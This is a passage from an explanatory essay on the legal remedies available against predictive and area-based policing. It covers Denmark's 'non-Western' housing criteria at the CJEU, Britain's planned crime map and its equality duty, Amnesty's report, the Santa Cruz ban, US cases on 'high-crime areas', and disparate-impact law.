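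One argument for Denmark's position is that "non-Western" covers people from dozens of countries who share no language, religion or culture, so it cannot describe an ethnic origin. But the definition of descendants weakens this argument, because it classifies people born in Denmark by their parents' origins. In February 2025 the court's adviser on the case, Advocate General Ćapeta, concluded that the law discriminated directly (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-417/23*, 2025).

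The court was more cautious, ruling on 18 December 2025 that the legislation may amount to direct or indirect discrimination (European Database of Asylum Law, *CJEU*). The Danish court must decide which, if either, applies (Atalay, 2026, *When Context Disappears*). If the discrimination is indirect, Denmark will need concrete evidence that its measures are necessary and that less disruptive ones would not work (Courthouse News). The answer matters beyond these tenants because seven related cases before Denmark's Supreme Court were waiting for the EU ruling (Court of Justice of the European Union, *CJEU summary of request for preliminary ruling*).

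An ethnic Danish tenant could have a claim too. In a 2015 case, *CHEZ*, a Bulgarian electricity company had put meters in a mostly Roma district at least six metres above the ground, too high for customers to read easily. The court held that a shopkeeper who was not Roma could complain, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. This reasoning suits area labels, which affect everyone in a place whatever their origin. But the directive covers housing and not policing, so a resident could not simply use the Danish ruling to challenge a patrol map.

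Danish residents can at least find out whether their area is labelled, because the government publishes the list every year, and someone who loses a lease can challenge that decision in court. Disputing the data is harder. A resident could point out a counting error, but the convictions would still count even if the resident showed that heavy policing had produced them. The court case concerns the ethnic criterion, and the conviction criterion could remain even if the tenants win.

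### Britain's predictive crime map

In August 2025, the UK government announced that it wanted an interactive map to predict knife crime and spot early signs of anti-social behaviour across England and Wales. Developers would examine how to combine police, council and social services data, including criminal records, the locations of past incidents and "behavioural patterns of known offenders". Government Technology's *Police to use AI crime mapping by 2030* reports an initial £4 million investment and a plan to have the map working by 2030.

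In April 2026 the map was still under development. Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026) describes a second phase, in which the map is to show, street by street, where knife crime, theft, shop crime, anti-social behaviour and violence against women and girls are most common. The map is one of five research programmes funded by the £50 million. Pilot projects will combine it with community work and problem-solving by police, and aim to cut local crime by 30%, starting with knife crime.

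That target will be hard to interpret unless the pilots include comparison areas. Suppose a street averages four knife offences a year but happens to have seven in the year officials choose it. A return to four would be a 43% drop without any intervention. Choosing at random which of the flagged streets get the pilot would solve this problem. Hospital data on stab wounds would also help, because they don't depend on how many people police search.

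The choice of data planned for the map also matters legally. The EU's rules no longer apply to British police, but under the Commission's test, a map that used only incident locations would be purely place-based, while one that analysed known offenders' behaviour might involve profiling. Another programme in the same £50 million package aims to identify high-risk knife carriers. If police combined its results with the map, an area's score could become part of how they assess a person.

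Britain has no specific ban on predictive policing. The main safeguard against biased forecasts is the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in *Bridges* that South Wales Police had breached this duty when it used facial recognition software, because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer's commercial secrecy did not excuse the force from investigating.

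The same reasoning should apply to a crime map. A police force would have to consider whether under-reporting or uneven patrols distort the map's forecasts, and could not rely on a vendor's assurances alone. But the duty concerns how public bodies make decisions, so a force that investigates a disparity properly may still decide to use the map. The Act also bans indirect discrimination in public functions, including policing. Residents can challenge a practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, which the police must then justify.

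### Amnesty's report and the police reply

Amnesty International UK published *Automated Racism*, a report on police prediction systems, in February 2025. It found that almost three-quarters of UK police forces used these systems. Amnesty counted 32 forces that had used them to predict crime in places and 11 that had used them to assess people. It argues that the data behind the systems reflect discriminatory policing, and it wants governments to ban the systems.

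Some of Amnesty's strongest evidence concerns systems that assess people rather than places. Prolific North's *Amnesty accuses Greater Manchester Police of “supercharging racism” with tech* cites a 2016 study which found that 89% of the people on a Manchester gang database were from ethnic minorities. That figure is weak evidence about a burglary map built from victims' reports. Amnesty's chief executive, Sacha Deshmukh, also said that predictive policing "does not lower crime". Trials of forecasts give this claim some support, but trials of ordinary hot-spot patrols have found reductions in crime, and many area-based systems are used to choose where those patrols go.

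The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that police use a "wide range of data" to prevent crime, and defended hot-spot policing and visible patrols, according to National Technology News' *UK police accused of using ‘racist’ prediction tools*. This is a reasonable defence of patrolling places with a lot of crime, but it doesn't address the objection that the data may identify the wrong places.

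Amnesty has a stronger case when it says that people have trouble challenging these systems. According to Computer Weekly, Amnesty found that they lack a clear forum for doing so. Amnesty International UK's *Ban predictive policing* calls for a right to know about the systems and "meaningful routes" to contest decisions. A resident can send a freedom of information request, but police may refuse to release details that could help offenders. A resident can also ask a court to review a force's decision to adopt a map, normally within three months. Someone who learns about the map a year later may be too late, which makes the right to know especially important. If the court finds that the force ignored its equality duty, it can quash the decision, which would help everyone in the area.

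### City bans in the United States

The United States has no national law like the AI Act, but some cities have written their own rules. In June 2020, Santa Cruz, California, an early user of PredPol, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Its ordinance covers predictions about places as well as people, so it applies to the systems that the EU's ban leaves out. The city council can approve an exception if it finds that the technology is supported by peer-reviewed research, protects civil rights and will not perpetuate bias.

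This puts the burden of proof on the police before any patrols start, and residents don't have to discover a forecast or show that it harmed them. However, a city ban applies only within the city, and its effect depends on how it defines predictive policing. Police might avoid the ban by switching to a map of last year's crimes, which might keep many of the same problems. In the Baltimore simulation, ordinary hot-spot maps also produced feedback loops and often had larger racial gaps than PredPol.

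### "High-crime area" as grounds for suspicion

In the US, the Fourth Amendment requires officers to have reasonable suspicion about a particular person before they stop them, even in a flagged area. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), a man ran away when he saw police in a part of Chicago known for drug dealing. The Supreme Court held that being in a high-crime area is one factor but does not justify a stop by itself. The area and the man's unprovoked flight together were enough.

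The court did not define a high-crime area. It set no cut-off and did not say which crimes count, over what period, or compared with which other places. Grunwald and Fagan (2019), in *The End of Intuition-Based High-Crime Areas*, examined more than two million stops by New York police and found that officers had called almost every block in the city high-crime. Their descriptions had almost no correlation with actual crime rates.

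A defence lawyer could test a forecast, but a judge who heard only that software had flagged a block could easily give it too much weight. A label such as PredPol's "top 20 boxes" always flags 20 places, however little crime there is, and in Plainfield fewer than one in 200 predictions matched a reported crime. To assess a forecast, the judge would need to know how often such predictions are right, what kind of crime the software predicted and whether earlier patrols had produced the records behind it. The kind of crime matters because a burglary forecast, for example, is not evidence that a pedestrian is carrying a gun.

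Federal judges disagreed about predictive policing in *United States v. Curry* (2020). Officers in Richmond, Virginia, were patrolling a housing estate after several shootings when they heard gunfire. They stopped a group of men nearby without specific grounds to suspect any of them. A federal appeals court ruled the stop unlawful by nine votes to six. In separate opinions, a dissenting judge defended predictive policing as a way to protect poor communities, and a judge in the majority warned that algorithms can repeat the biases in their data.

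Someone whom police stop illegally can sue or ask a court to exclude the evidence, but the defence may never learn that a forecast sent the officers to that area. Neighbours who see more patrols but are never stopped can't use either remedy.

### Disparate-impact claims

Residents might instead argue that a forecast burdens one racial group more than others. American lawyers call this a disparate-impact claim. It doesn't require proof of intent to discriminate, but a constitutional discrimination claim does, as the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976). A police department that adopts a map to reduce burglary can usually deny any racial purpose, even if the map sends most patrols to Black neighbourhoods.

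Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination by bodies that receive federal money, which includes most police departments. The Justice Department's regulations extended the ban to practices with a discriminatory effect, known as disparate impact. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private individuals cannot sue under those regulations, so residents depended on the federal government to enforce them. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations.

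The department argues that Title VI itself bans only intentional discrimination, and that pressure to avoid unequal results pushes organisations to make decisions by race. That concern has some basis for area forecasts, because a police department that equalised patrols between racial groups without asking why recorded crime differed could leave victims with less protection. But without disparate-impact rules, federal investigators lose a reason to check whether the records are wrong, and errors in police data rarely come with evidence of intent.

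State law can fill part of the gap. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 lets residents sue state and local governments over policies with a racially discriminatory effect. In 2013 an Illinois appeals court allowed a neighbourhood association to proceed with a claim that Chicago sent fewer officers to minority neighbourhoods and answered emergency calls there more slowly. The case concerned how a city divides its police between places, although it did not involve a forecast. The residents could rely on differences between neighbourhoods without showing that police had mistreated any individual resident.
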